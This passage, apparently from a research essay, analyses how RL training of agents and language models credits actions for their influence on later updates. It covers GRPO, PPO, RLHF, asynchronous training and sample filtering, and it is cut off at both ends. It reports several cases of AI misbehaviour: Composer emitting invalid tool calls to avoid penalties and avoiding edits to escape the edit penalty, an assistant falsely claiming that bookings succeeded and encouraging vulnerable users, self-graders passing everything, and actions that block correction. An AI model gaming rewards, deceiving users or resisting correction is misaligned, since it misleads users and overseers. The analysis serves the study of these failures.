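Old responses can also pass on behaviour without any comparison of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) first reruns the original training algorithm on archived responses, which generally makes training collapse. It then trains the starting model to imitate the same responses, in their original order and without separating right answers from wrong ones, and this recovers the performance of the original run. Responses from the last few steps are often enough. This imitation copies whatever the earlier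 policy tended to do, so a habit can pass from one model to the next even if no reward favoured it.

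## What changes when a neural network replaces the table

Langlois and Everitt prove convergence only for learners that store their values in a table. Large systems use neural networks, which compute every output from the same parameters. An update made in one situation can therefore change behaviour in many others. This gives an action more ways to influence later policies, but it does not necessarily mean that training credits the action for that influence.

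### What the theorems assume

The theorems use an update rule that gives each state-action pair its own step size, which is zero for every pair except the one the agent has just experienced. A neural network can't update one pair in isolation, because changing its parameters to correct one estimate also changes others.

The theorems also require the agent to experience every state-action pair infinitely often. A robot with a camera may never see exactly the same image twice, so its network has to estimate most values from similar images.

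When these conditions hold, a table's values converge, but a network's may not. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* that when DQN learns to play Atari games, a handful of updates changes the preferred action in a large fraction of states. Value estimates can also grow without limit when a learner combines a network with bootstrapping and off-policy data. However, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* that several successful algorithms combine all three.

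The formula for REINFORCE's average update requires only that the action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, so it holds for networks too. If every return counts only rewards received before the update, a network trained with REINFORCE gets no credit for improving later policies.

### One parameter for two situations

With a table, REINFORCE learns to exploit the flawed reward in Simulation-Oversight's Sim state, because the forced aborts this causes happen in other episodes, in Real. If one parameter controlled exploitation in both Sim and Real, the aborts would occur in episodes that train that parameter. It might seem that the parameter would receive the penalty for aborts that is missing with a table.

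To check this, suppose the policy exploits with the same probability $q$ in Sim and Real, and otherwise completes the task. It always chooses Real (and so arrives there 90% of the time), it never intends to abort, and the developers record its intended actions. In Real, the supervisor lets it act with probability $1-q$, and it then earns $2+q$ on average. Otherwise it earns −3. Its average reward is

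$$J(q) = 0.9\,\big[(1-q)(2+q) - 3q\big] + 0.1q,$$

which changes with $q$ at the rate

$$J'(q) = 0.9\,(-4-2q) + 0.1.$$

REINFORCE treats the chance of an intervention as fixed, so it pushes $q$ in proportion to

$$0.9\,(1-q) + 0.1.$$

The true slope and REINFORCE's push differ in sign at every value of $q$. At $q = 0.5$, for example, the slope is −4.4 and the push is +0.55. Training therefore moves the policy towards always exploiting, which earns −2.6, although never exploiting would earn 1.8. If the policy can also learn where to go, it starts to prefer Sim once $q$ passes about 0.37 and ends up behaving the same way as the tabular learner.

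The shared parameter does receive the −3 rewards, but their effects cancel out on average. The supervisor's test uses a fresh random draw from the policy, so an abort is equally likely whether the agent intended to exploit or to complete the task, and the penalty discourages whichever action it intended.

Suppose instead that the supervisor reused the agent's random draw, so that the simulated action always matched the intended one. Every attempt to exploit in Real would then lead to an abort, REINFORCE's push would be $0.9\,(-3-2) + 0.1 = -4.4$, and the policy would learn to complete the task. REINFORCE can learn from the penalty only if the penalty depends on the recorded action, and it isn't enough for the same parameter to affect both the penalty and the action.

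### How far an update reaches

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, give a general formula for the effect of sharing in language models. If a model trains on response $y$ to problem $x$ with a small step size $\eta$, the log-probability of another response $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by about

$$\eta\, A(x,y)\; \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x').$$

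The advantage $A(x,y)$ depends on how well the model did on $x$. The dot product measures how much the two responses rely on the same parameters. In a table, this product is zero for actions in different states.

The update-influence term contains the same kind of dot product, because it credits an action for moving the parameters in a direction that raises later return. When an incentive to influence updates is *present*, sharing parameters can therefore strengthen it. But sharing doesn't reveal the incentive, because the ordinary update weights the score of $y$ only by $A(x,y)$, which leaves out any benefit on $x'$.

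Nguyen and colleagues give an example of behaviour spreading without such credit. Qwen2.5-Math, a family of language models, solves some maths problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. At first, ordinary language was more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva, one of the tests. As training progressed, the model also stopped using code on Minerva. It never trained on the Minerva problems, so rewards for them could not have caused the change.

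Shared parameters also limit what PPO-style clipping can do, because clipping acts only on responses in the current batch. Nguyen and colleagues tracked another set of responses, written by the original model, and found that more and more moved outside the clipping range during training.

They also found that updates increasingly lowered the probability of the original model's correct solutions. This alone is weak evidence of harm, since a model that switches to different correct solutions must make the old ones less likely. Their test results are more informative. After training with GRPO, three models solved more problems on the first attempt, but when given many attempts, they solved fewer than before in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test.

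### Merged states

In Krueger and colleagues' dilemma, the agent couldn't see its previous action, so it had to use one estimate for two different situations. A network can have the same problem even when its input distinguishes the situations, because it may represent them too similarly.

Take the buffer in which one policy version cooperates 95% of the time and another defects 95% of the time, and suppose that each record shows which version produced it. A network that fully uses this information finds that defecting is better by 0.5. One that ignores it finds that cooperating is better by 0.31. If its estimates lie a fraction $\kappa$ of the way from the separate averages to the pooled ones, it values defecting above cooperating by

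$$0.5\,(1-\kappa) - 0.31\,\kappa.$$

This becomes negative when $\kappa$ exceeds about 0.62, so the network has to lose most of the distinction before its preference reverses.

Merging states causes this error only when the learner's estimates also combine data from different policy versions. Krueger and colleagues' REINFORCE learner couldn't see its previous action either, yet it almost always defected without an outer loop. Within a single policy version, the previous action doesn't affect how likely the agent is to cooperate now, so there is no correlation to mistake for an effect of cooperating.

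PPO's critic can learn a mistaken correlation across policy versions without a replay buffer, because its weights carry over from one rollout to the next. The critic values states, so the mistake affects an action's credit through the states that follow it. Suppose the policy versions that earned the most also happened to leave a light on. A critic that doesn't distinguish between versions may then value lit rooms too highly, and PPO will credit actions that turn on the light until new data corrects the estimate.

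### Signs of the training stage

A network may also detect details that reveal how far training has progressed, such as a date, a software version or text the model wrote earlier. These details can reduce mistakes from pooling by letting the network compare actions within the same stage of training. But they can also let a bootstrapping critic credit an action across an update.

In the earlier example, setting the flag reduces reward by 0.1 and blocks a correction. Suppose that the critic's input doesn't include the flag, but at the end of the rollout it includes a message about whether a correction is coming, and the message is right 80% of the time. If half of the critic's training data comes from flagged states, it learns a value of 0.9 when the message indicates no correction and 0.6 when it indicates one. On average, it then assigns flagged states a value of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times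 0.6 = 0.84$ and unflagged states a value of 0.66. The difference of 0.18 is well above the 0.101 needed to make the advantage of setting the flag positive. A message that was right about 73% of the time would be enough.

These figures are calculated, and no experiment appears to have isolated this effect. Without a critic that estimates reward from after the update, a network may still learn to behave differently at different stages, but it gets no credit for changing what happens at the next stage.

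### Behaviour that persists without credit

Some behaviour survives training because the policy rarely tries anything better. Suppose a policy chooses between a behaviour with reward 0 and an alternative with reward 1, and a single parameter controls the choice. If it picks the alternative with probability $p$, REINFORCE's average update is proportional to $p(1-p)$. The update always increases $p$, but it is tiny when the policy almost never tries the alternative. Supervised training on examples of the alternative gives an update proportional to $1-p$, which is largest when the alternative is rare.

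The table shows roughly how many average updates it takes to make the alternative as common as the habit, with a step size of 0.1.

| Initial probability of the alternative | REINFORCE | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 130 | 31 |
| 1% | 1,080 | 56 |
| 0.1% | 10,100 | 79 |

If a model starts with two such habits, one at 90% and one at 99%, after 500 REINFORCE updates the first has fallen to about 3% and the second is still at 98%. The habits that remain late in training will therefore tend to be those that produced little data for correcting them. The average update at every step made both habits less likely, even though the result may look as if training had taught the model to avoid correction.

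### Ray interference

Shared parameters can make this delay worse. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, study a task with two contexts, where action 1 is correct in the first and action 2 in the second. A correct action pays 1 and a wrong one pays 0. The policy has one parameter for each context and another that shifts both contexts towards action 1 or action 2. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the success rates in the two contexts, REINFORCE's small average updates change the first at a rate of

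$$\dot J_1 = J_1(1-J_1)\,\big[\,2J_1(1-J_1) - J_2(1-J_2)\,\big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the policy's gain in the first context from learning there, and the second is its loss there from learning in the second context, through the shared parameter. With success rates of 5% and 30%, the brackets contain $0.095 - 0.21$, which is negative. Training therefore makes the policy worse in the first context, even though the correct action there always earns more reward. Its performance there recovers only as the second context is nearly solved, and by then it has few successes in the first context to learn from.

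In simulations by Schaul and colleagues, about 20% of runs that started with low success rates went through a plateau where learning almost stopped. These plateaus disappeared when the researchers gave each context separate parameters, trained on random actions, or used supervised learning. In a version with eight contexts, most runs learned the later contexts one at a time, and the plateaus grew exponentially longer.

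Training on one task can strengthen a bad habit in another and delay its correction. The update that strengthens the habit gives it no credit for that delay, and would be the same if the habit had no later consequences.

Language models show a similar pattern. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 hard maths problems, with and without 256 easier ones. With the easier problems added, the model improved faster on the hard ones at first but ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on the hard problems alone.

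If every response to a problem fails, none is better than average, so GRPO's update for that problem is zero. With a success rate of 0.1% and 32 responses per problem, this happens 97% of the time. The average update still points towards the correct solution, but it comes entirely from the other 3% of cases.

Qu and colleagues got around this by also training the model on versions of the hard problems that included the beginning of a human-written solution. The model solved more of those problems, and what it learned carried over to the versions without the hint. Here, sharing parameters helped the model correct its behaviour on problems for which it had almost no useful data.

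### Committing to a poor action

The examples so far use average updates, but an actual training run can also get stuck through unlucky sampling. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares ordinary policy gradients with the *natural policy gradient*, which rescales the update so that learning about rare actions isn't so slow. In a one-state problem with a table, the natural policy gradient raises the entry for a sampled action $a$ by $\eta\, r(a)/\pi(a)$.

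Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.5, the policy starts by choosing each half the time, and the step size is 1. The average update always favours the better action. But each time the policy picks the worse one, that action becomes more likely, because its reward is still positive. Direct calculation gives about a 24% chance that the policy never tries the better action.

Mei and colleagues describe this with a *committal rate*, which measures how quickly an action's probability approaches 1 if the policy samples that action every time. The probability of sampling any other action shrinks exponentially with the natural gradient, so the policy may never sample one again. With the ordinary policy gradient, it shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ updates, slowly enough that the policy is certain to sample another action eventually.

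*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that a policy trained with the natural gradient and a fixed negative baseline can choose the worse of two actions forever. This can happen because a baseline below every reward makes any sampled action more likely, even the worse one.

These proofs cover tables with noise-free rewards. Mei and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism explains why PPO's results depend so much on the random seed, since researchers often interpret PPO as a form of natural policy gradient. They leave open how PPO's limits on each update affect the mechanism.

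### Getting stuck with perfect data

A network can also keep a poor behaviour for reasons unrelated to its data. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-parameter policy that chooses between four actions with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6. The actions' scores are, in that order, $-2w_2$, $w_2$, $-w_1$ and $2w_1$, and a higher score makes an action more likely. Even with exact gradients, the policy can get stuck on the action with reward 8. To reach the best action, it would have to reverse the sign of $w_2$, and on the way it would shift towards the actions with rewards of 7 and 6.

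If the actions with rewards of 8 and 7 swap scores, then with a suitable step size the policy reaches the best action from any starting point. According to Lin and colleagues, a key requirement for guaranteeing this is that some setting of the parameters ranks all the actions in order of reward. A table always meets this requirement because it can give each action any score. But the requirement isn't sufficient, as another of their examples shows. Three actions have rewards of 12, 8 and 4, and one setting of the parameters gives scores equal to the rewards, yet from some starting points the policy doesn't converge to the best action. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) leaves open the exact conditions for convergence and the extension to neural networks.

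Developers can partly separate these explanations by making the policy try the alternative more often. If the habit then disappears, it probably persisted because the policy had too little data on the alternative. If it remains, the network may be stuck, or training may be rewarding the habit for its later effects. Removing the later benefit and changing nothing else would distinguish the two.

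## Where outcome-reward training of language models falls

A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, but its training is simpler than a robot's in one way. In the basic set-up, the model writes one response to one prompt, a scoring rule gives the whole response a reward, and the episode ends. This set-up hides the incentive to influence updates. Many recent systems depart from it, and some of them credit earlier actions with later reward.

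### RLHF with a reward model

RLHF starts from a model that developers have already trained on example answers. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the *reward model* $r_\phi$, learns to predict which one they prefer. The language model then writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write its reward as

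$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. It lowers the reward for responses that are more likely under the current model than under a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model from the start of this stage. Without this penalty, the model's text becomes less coherent.

This reward depends directly on $\theta$, but REINFORCE treats it as a fixed number. In many settings that would leave out part of the gradient. Here the omitted term, $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)]$, is zero because the average score is zero, so REINFORCE follows the full gradient, including the penalty's contribution.

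Developers have usually run this stage with PPO, treating each *token* (a word or piece of a word) as an action and training a critic on partial responses. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the critic is unnecessary, since the reward model scores only complete responses and the whole response can count as one action. In their experiments, PPO earned the highest reward at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic's later predictions cancel, and the reward fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$. A plain policy gradient beat PPO in win rate by 3.2% to 20.3%, depending on the dataset and model.

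### GRPO and checkable outcomes

For mathematics and programming, software can often check the result, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. The reward is then typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. A common algorithm for training on such rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced using a learned reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes GRPO as similar to PPO but without a critic.

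GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and gives every token in response $i$ the advantage

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

The group mean includes the response's own reward, which shrinks the average update by a factor of $1 - 1/G$ but doesn't change its direction. *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 responses per prompt, so the factor is 0.98. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. For large groups and rewards of 0 and 1, the average update for a prompt is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the current success rate. This objective differs from the success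 rate itself, but it doesn't include the success rate of later versions of the model.

### Why no credit crosses the update

Suppose a response also changes the next update in a way that makes later versions of the model more successful. The checker still gives it the same $r_i$, and the other responses in the group keep their rewards, so its advantage doesn't change. GRPO therefore behaves like REINFORCE with a baseline, and the incentive to influence updates stays hidden.

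The same is true of RLHF with PPO if each response is a separate episode, because the episode ends before the update and the next prompt doesn't depend on the response.

*DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling, so clipping had no effect and the update was an ordinary policy gradient. Taking several gradient steps on the same responses wouldn't credit them for rewards earned after an update either, because the advantages stay fixed, as in PPO.

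A model's behaviour depends only partly on the algorithm's incentives. Jang and colleagues (2026) showed that trained models can alter their exploration to affect their own training. We could neither predict this behaviour nor rule it out from the algorithm's incentives alone.

### Responses that continue under new weights

A model working on a long task may write tens of thousands of tokens, and some responses take much longer than others. If training waits for the slowest one, hardware sits idle. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo et al., 2025) therefore updates the model while it is writing. The generator pauses briefly, receives the new parameters and continues from the same token. On mathematical problems, the model learned about twice as fast as it did when generation and training alternated.

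Several newer systems do the same. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) notes that several policies may contribute to a single episode. *Li²SAO* (2026) stores each token's probability when the model writes it, because tokens may come from different versions of the model. *Motif 3* (2026) also keeps the intermediate results that the old parameters computed for the earlier text, so the next token comes from a mixture that matches no single version.

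Composer 2, a programming model with about a trillion parameters, is a large example. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training and generation that run independently, with new parameters arriving partway through a task. For each problem, the algorithm samples a group of attempts and subtracts a group baseline. Cursor doesn't divide by the standard deviation because that magnifies small differences in behaviour when all attempts are equally correct.

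In these systems, an early token can get credit for reward that depends on what a later version of the model writes. But this doesn't reward the token for influencing the update that produced that version. PipelineRL sends only finished responses to the trainer, so a response can't contribute to an update that arrives before it ends. That update comes from other responses, whose tokens the model samples independently. Composer 2 assigns the final reward to every token in an attempt, which also can't happen before the attempt ends.

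The arrangement can still reward good timing. If updates improve the model, a better version may write the final answer of a response that takes longer. At the rate of improvement in DORA, waiting for three updates would add at most about 0.0034 to the expected reward. Composer 2 penalises long attempts, which discourages waiting. If an update made the model less successful, finishing before it arrived would give a higher expected reward. In both cases, the update would be the same whatever the response did.

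*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) trains on unfinished responses. The model writes up to 8,000 tokens, the algorithm updates the policy on them, and the new policy continues the same responses, up to a limit of 24,000 tokens. The first part of a response can therefore change the policy that writes the rest.

The critic makes it possible for training to reward this. It learns from the final rewards of completed responses, so it can learn to value openings that improve the next update and thereby lead to better endings. When the model writes a similar opening later, the critic's estimate raises its advantage before the response is finished. This is credit for influencing an update, but it is probably tiny. A batch contains 512 prompts with 16 responses each, or 8,192 responses. An opening contributes about 1/8,192 of the update and gets credit only for the effect on its own ending,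 not for the benefit to the other 8,191. (This estimate follows from the method's design and is not a measured effect.)

### Files, memory and services that persist

A language model that works as an agent can write files, run programs and call online services. If the results of these actions remain after the episode, they can affect later rewards and training data. Composer 2's training limits this by running each attempt in its own virtual machine and sending internet traffic through a service that restricts it. Some of the model's tools still depend on services outside the virtual machine, including a copy of Cursor's production backend.

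An environment that persists across updates creates an incentive to change it for later versions, but persistence alone doesn't reveal that incentive. Suppose an agent leaves a file that helps the next version solve its tasks. Under GRPO, the score depends only on the agent's own task, so the agent gets no credit for leaving the file, though the next version can get credit for using it well.

Persistent files can also create the kind of misleading correlation that made the myopic Q-learner cooperate. Attempts that start with a useful note may succeed more often and also tend to write the note again, so writing it again appears to improve the outcome. A policy gradient computed from fresh data is free of this error on average, but pooling data from different policy versions without correction can bring it back.

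Training can credit an action for its lasting effects when the return covers more than one task. *Explore More, Drift Less* describes SAGE, a method that keeps a library of skills from one task to the next and rewards the model partly for using it. If the whole sequence of tasks ends before the update, training can credit an action for reward from later tasks in the sequence, but not for reward earned after the update.

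Composer 2 has a form of memory within each attempt: when its context fills up, it summarises its progress and continues from the summary. Cursor applies the final reward to all the text in the attempt, including the summaries, so a summary gets credit for helping the model finish. If the model receives new parameters after writing a summary, the older version's summary gets credit for helping the newer version, although it hasn't affected the update.

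A critic can extend the credit further. When the training system cuts an attempt short, the PPO version of *T2SPO* (2026) credits the attempt with the critic's estimate of the reward that would have followed. If the environment then continues under a new policy instead of resetting, actions taken before the update could get credit for reward expected after it, as in the correction-blocking example.

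When developers measure a reward late, it can also depend on updates made after the response. If a company scores conversations by whether the user is still a customer a month later, newer versions of the model may have served that user in the meantime. A response that changes what the user asks for also changes what the next version learns from, so it could get credit for how well that version performs.

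GRPO has a further problem when attempts in the same group share a service. Suppose one of eight attempts overloads a server and lowers the other seven rewards by 0.2 each. The group mean falls by $7 \times 0.2 / 8 = 0.175$, so that attempt's advantage rises by 0.175 before any division by the standard deviation. Raising the other rewards by 0.2 each would lower its advantage by the same amount. This perverse incentive arises within a single batch. If the damage lasts into the next batch and affects all attempts there equally, subtracting the new group's mean cancels the effect, and the attempt that caused the damage gets no further credit.

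### Reward models that learn from the policy

A reward model also persists between updates. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that retrains the reward model during the run, because an old one may no longer score the current policy's responses well. The new training set comes from the policy's own responses and 10% of the earlier data. The algorithm also replaces the reference model with the current policy.

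A response can therefore affect the reward that later responses receive. Suppose a certain style earns no extra reward now, but the next reward model would overrate it if trained on examples of it. GRPO gives the style no extra credit before the reward model changes. If the style happens to be common enough to cause the error, the next round will reinforce it. No update rewarded the policy for shaping its reward model, though the result may look deliberate.

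Replacing the reference model can also help a habit persist. With $\beta = 0.04$, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the RLHF formula lowers the reward by $0.04 \ln 10 \approx 0.09$ for a response that has become ten times as likely as under the reference model. Once the current policy becomes the reference, this penalty disappears, and moving back towards the earlier behaviour incurs a penalty instead. Training again gives the policy no credit for causing this change.

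### Models that grade themselves

Some training systems use the same model to write and grade responses. The grade $r_\theta(x,y)$ then changes with the parameters, and the gradient of its average is

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}[\nabla r_\theta(x,y)].$$

The first term reinforces writing responses that get high grades, and the second reinforces grading more generously. The corresponding second term for the KL penalty was zero, but this one usually isn't. Training that treats the grade as a fixed number omits it. The model may still come to grade more generously because writing and grading share parameters, but that would be a side effect.

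The result is different if the algorithm also trains the model on the text of the grade it gives its own answer, and uses that grade as the reward. Suppose the model passes its answer with probability $q$, whether or not the answer is correct, and each pass earns 1. REINFORCE's average update to the log-odds of passing is then $q(1-q)$, which is positive whenever $0 < q < 1$, so the model learns to pass everything. Each pass is rewarded within its own episode, so this doesn't require any credit from later updates. Developers can prevent it by training only on the answer or by using a separate grader.

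A model that raises its grades for every response equally gains nothing under GRPO, because the group mean rises by the same amount. More generous grading changes the advantages only when it favours some responses over others.

### Learning to influence users

The clearest experiments on training language models with user feedback predate most of these systems. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, on approval from simulated users. In each iteration, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it on those with strongly positive or strongly negative feedback. Their algorithm, KTO, isn't a policy-gradient method, but they got similar results in preliminary tests with another algorithm.

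In one scenario, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but its tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant mentioned the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk users out of booking. In another, simulated users asked for support with harmful habits. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice.

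In all of these cases, the influence raised feedback within the same episode. Conversations lasted one or two turns and received feedback before the next round of training. The users came from a fixed simulator, so manipulating one could not change the feedback in a later iteration. In a scenario where the assistant persuaded users to take a harmful action, the simulated user reported a good experience in the second turn, which raised the feedback for that conversation. Williams and colleagues also tried episodes of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to increase the harmful behaviour significantly beyond the level seen with one or two.

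The experiments therefore show that a model can learn to manipulate people without training assigning any credit across updates. They don't show that it learned to shape its future training data, and removing any incentive to do so wouldn't have prevented the manipulation. Williams and colleagues tried using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. In the booking scenario, this stopped the assistant from falsely saying that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead.

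*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) later found related problems with a deployed chatbot. The developers trained models to predict whether users would continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when it contained thanks and flattery, and seldom gave one for a useful clarifying question. The developers judged these predictors unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning and used them only as additional scores for ranking candidate responses. Users return after an update, so the incentive to shape their later behaviour may be present, but the biases the developers found again concern reward within the current conversation.

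### Truncated sampling

Tokens can also be sampled from a different distribution than the policy gradient assumes. Many systems sample only from a model's most likely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps a fixed number of them, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold. The sampler then scales up the probabilities of the tokens it kept. This modification depends on the policy's own probabilities, as in a MAMDP.

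Suppose the policy gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the top-p threshold is 0.9. The sampler keeps the first two and chooses them 66.7% and 33.3% of the time. If the trainer still computes the score from the original probabilities, the average score is

$$(0.667 - 0.6,\; 0.333 - 0.3,\; 0 - 0.1) \approx (0.067,\; 0.033,\; -0.1).$$

This isn't zero, so a baseline no longer cancels out. Even though the sampler never draws the third token, adding a positive constant to every advantage makes that token less likely, and adding a negative constant makes it more likely.

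GRPO can push probability towards tokens that the sampler excludes, even though the advantages in a group add up to zero. Many systems give each token equal weight, so long responses count for more. If a correct response of 1,000 tokens has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one of 3,000 tokens has an advantage of −0.5, the average advantage per token is −0.25, which pushes probability towards the excluded tokens.

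Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026) prove a general version of this result in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*. For any sampler that favours tokens already likely under the policy, to first order, a constant positive advantage concentrates the policy's choices and a constant negative one spreads them out. In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model, the two common ways of treating responses that exceeded the length limit had opposite effects on this spread, but the difference nearly disappeared with exact sampling.

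Weighting tokens by their probability under the policy divided by their probability under the sampler doesn't solve the problem. In the example, both kept tokens get a weight of 0.9, which leaves 90% of the unwanted update. Wang and colleagues measured 98% remaining in their experiment. The correction used for action masks does work. The trainer records which tokens the sampler kept and computes the score from their rescaled probabilities. In a 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy after ten updates was 8.8 percentage points higher with this correction than without it. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes the same correction but avoids needing it by sampling from all tokens.

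Even the corrected gradient is incomplete because it treats the set of allowed tokens as fixed. If the second token's probability falls from 30% to 29.9% and the third's rises to 10.1%, the first two together no longer reach the threshold, so the sampler also keeps the third. The third token's chance of being chosen then jumps from 0 to 10.1%. The gradient gives the policy no credit for causing that jump, just as REINFORCE gives no credit for changing a supervisor's rule.

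### Constrained decoding and forced endings

*Constrained decoding* allows only tokens that fit a required format, such as valid code. The permitted tokens depend on the text so far, not on the policy, so computing the score from the restricted probabilities gives the full gradient.

Suppose the format requires a closing bracket that the unrestricted model would choose with probability 0.7. The restricted probability is 1, so the correct score is zero. Using the unrestricted probabilities instead gives an update of $0.3\,\hat A$ to the bracket's entry. This makes the bracket more likely after above-average responses and less likely after below-average ones, even though the model had no choice. The corrected update avoids this but, as with other masks, doesn't prepare the model to work without the constraint.

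Developers may also limit how long a model can reason. At the limit, the system inserts a marker that ends the reasoning and lets the model answer. The insertion depends only on the length of the text, so it can count as part of the environment. The trainer should then compute the policy update from the tokens the model chose and leave out the marker. *Explore More, Drift Less* and *T2SPO* similarly exclude environment text from the update. If cutting the reasoning short leads to worse answers, the model can learn to finish in time.

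If the trainer instead treats the marker as the model's own choice, the policy may learn to end its reasoning less often. Responses that reach the limit often score below their group's average, and their negative advantage would make the marker less likely. More responses would then reach the limit. When a response ends without any answer, developers can count it as a failure or leave it out of the update, which raises a separate problem. Composer 2 keeps such responses in training.

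### Different engines for sampling and training

Large systems usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters, because they round numbers differently and calculate in a different order. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found cases where the two programs gave the highest probability to different tokens.

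The problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. A small rounding difference can change which parts the model uses. Composer 2 reduces this by recording the choice during generation and reusing it in training, with some exceptions for implausible choices.

The generator samples each token, but the trainer computes the score from its own version of the policy, so the average score is no longer zero, as with truncated sampling. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) points out that correcting the gradient leaves a second problem, because developers still optimise the policy as the trainer computes it, while users get the policy as the generator computes it.

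*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* separates the effect of the generator's calculations from the effect of outdated parameters, using a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on number puzzles. On-policy training reached 46.5% accuracy. With a low-precision generator, an uncorrected policy gradient reached 26.4%, and subtracting the generator's average score at each token restored accuracy to 46.5%. With a generator that kept its initial parameters for all 40 steps, the same correction reached only 12.2%, and adding importance weights raised this to 32.0%.

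The difference arises because rounding errors stay about the same size during training, while outdated parameters create a feedback loop. A biased update moves the trainer further from the generator, which increases the bias in the next update. Data from one round can therefore distort many later updates, but the algorithm doesn't credit any token for causing the distortion.

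## When discarding samples rewards avoiding an update

Developers rarely train on everything a model produces. They drop samples that look broken, were cut off, or provide no useful training signal, usually to keep noise out of the update. If the model's behaviour affects which samples they drop, this filtering can change what training rewards.

### Composer's broken tool calls

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer partly on its live users. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the new version before release. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the version that the update will change.

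Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command. The pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls as negative examples.

In a second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates fall steeply if nobody intervenes. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function.

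This is Cursor's own account, and it doesn't report how common the broken calls were or compare two runs that differed only in the discarding rule. Broken calls can also multiply for other reasons. In *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a small research agent received an error message after each malformed call and could continue. After about 40 training steps, it often collapsed into producing many malformed calls, even though nobody was discarding them. Still, the mechanism Cursor describes follows from the update rule.

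### What a dropped sample is worth

A policy gradient is a sum over samples, in which the gradient of each sample's log-probability is multiplied by its advantage. Dropping a sample therefore has the same effect on the sum as giving it an advantage of zero, which is better than the negative advantage a failed attempt would otherwise get.

Suppose a model either tries a task or emits a malformed call, which the pipeline drops. Trying succeeds 20% of the time, for a reward of 1, and otherwise gets −1, so it earns −0.6 on average. The policy tries with probability 0.9. Each time it does, the score for the malformed call's entry (its *logit*) is −0.1. With a baseline of zero, the average update to that entry, per unit of step size, is

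$$0.9 \times (-0.6) \times (-0.1) = +0.054.$$

No malformed call contributes to this number. Failed attempts make trying less likely, and the malformed call gains the probability that trying loses.

If the developers keep malformed calls and score them −1, these samples add $0.1 \times (-1) \times 0.9 = -0.09$. The total is then −0.036, and the behaviour becomes rarer.

More generally, if $m$ is the probability of a malformed call, $\bar r$ the average reward for trying and $b$ the baseline, dropping malformed calls changes their entry by

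$$m(1-m)\,(b - \bar r).$$

Dropping a sample therefore has the same effect as giving it the baseline reward. With a baseline of zero, this favours malformed calls only on tasks that the model fails more than half the time. On a task with a 90% success rate, the update is −0.072, which makes malformed calls less likely. This would explain why Composer made malformed calls only on tasks it was likely to fail.

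| Treatment | Baseline | Update to the entry |
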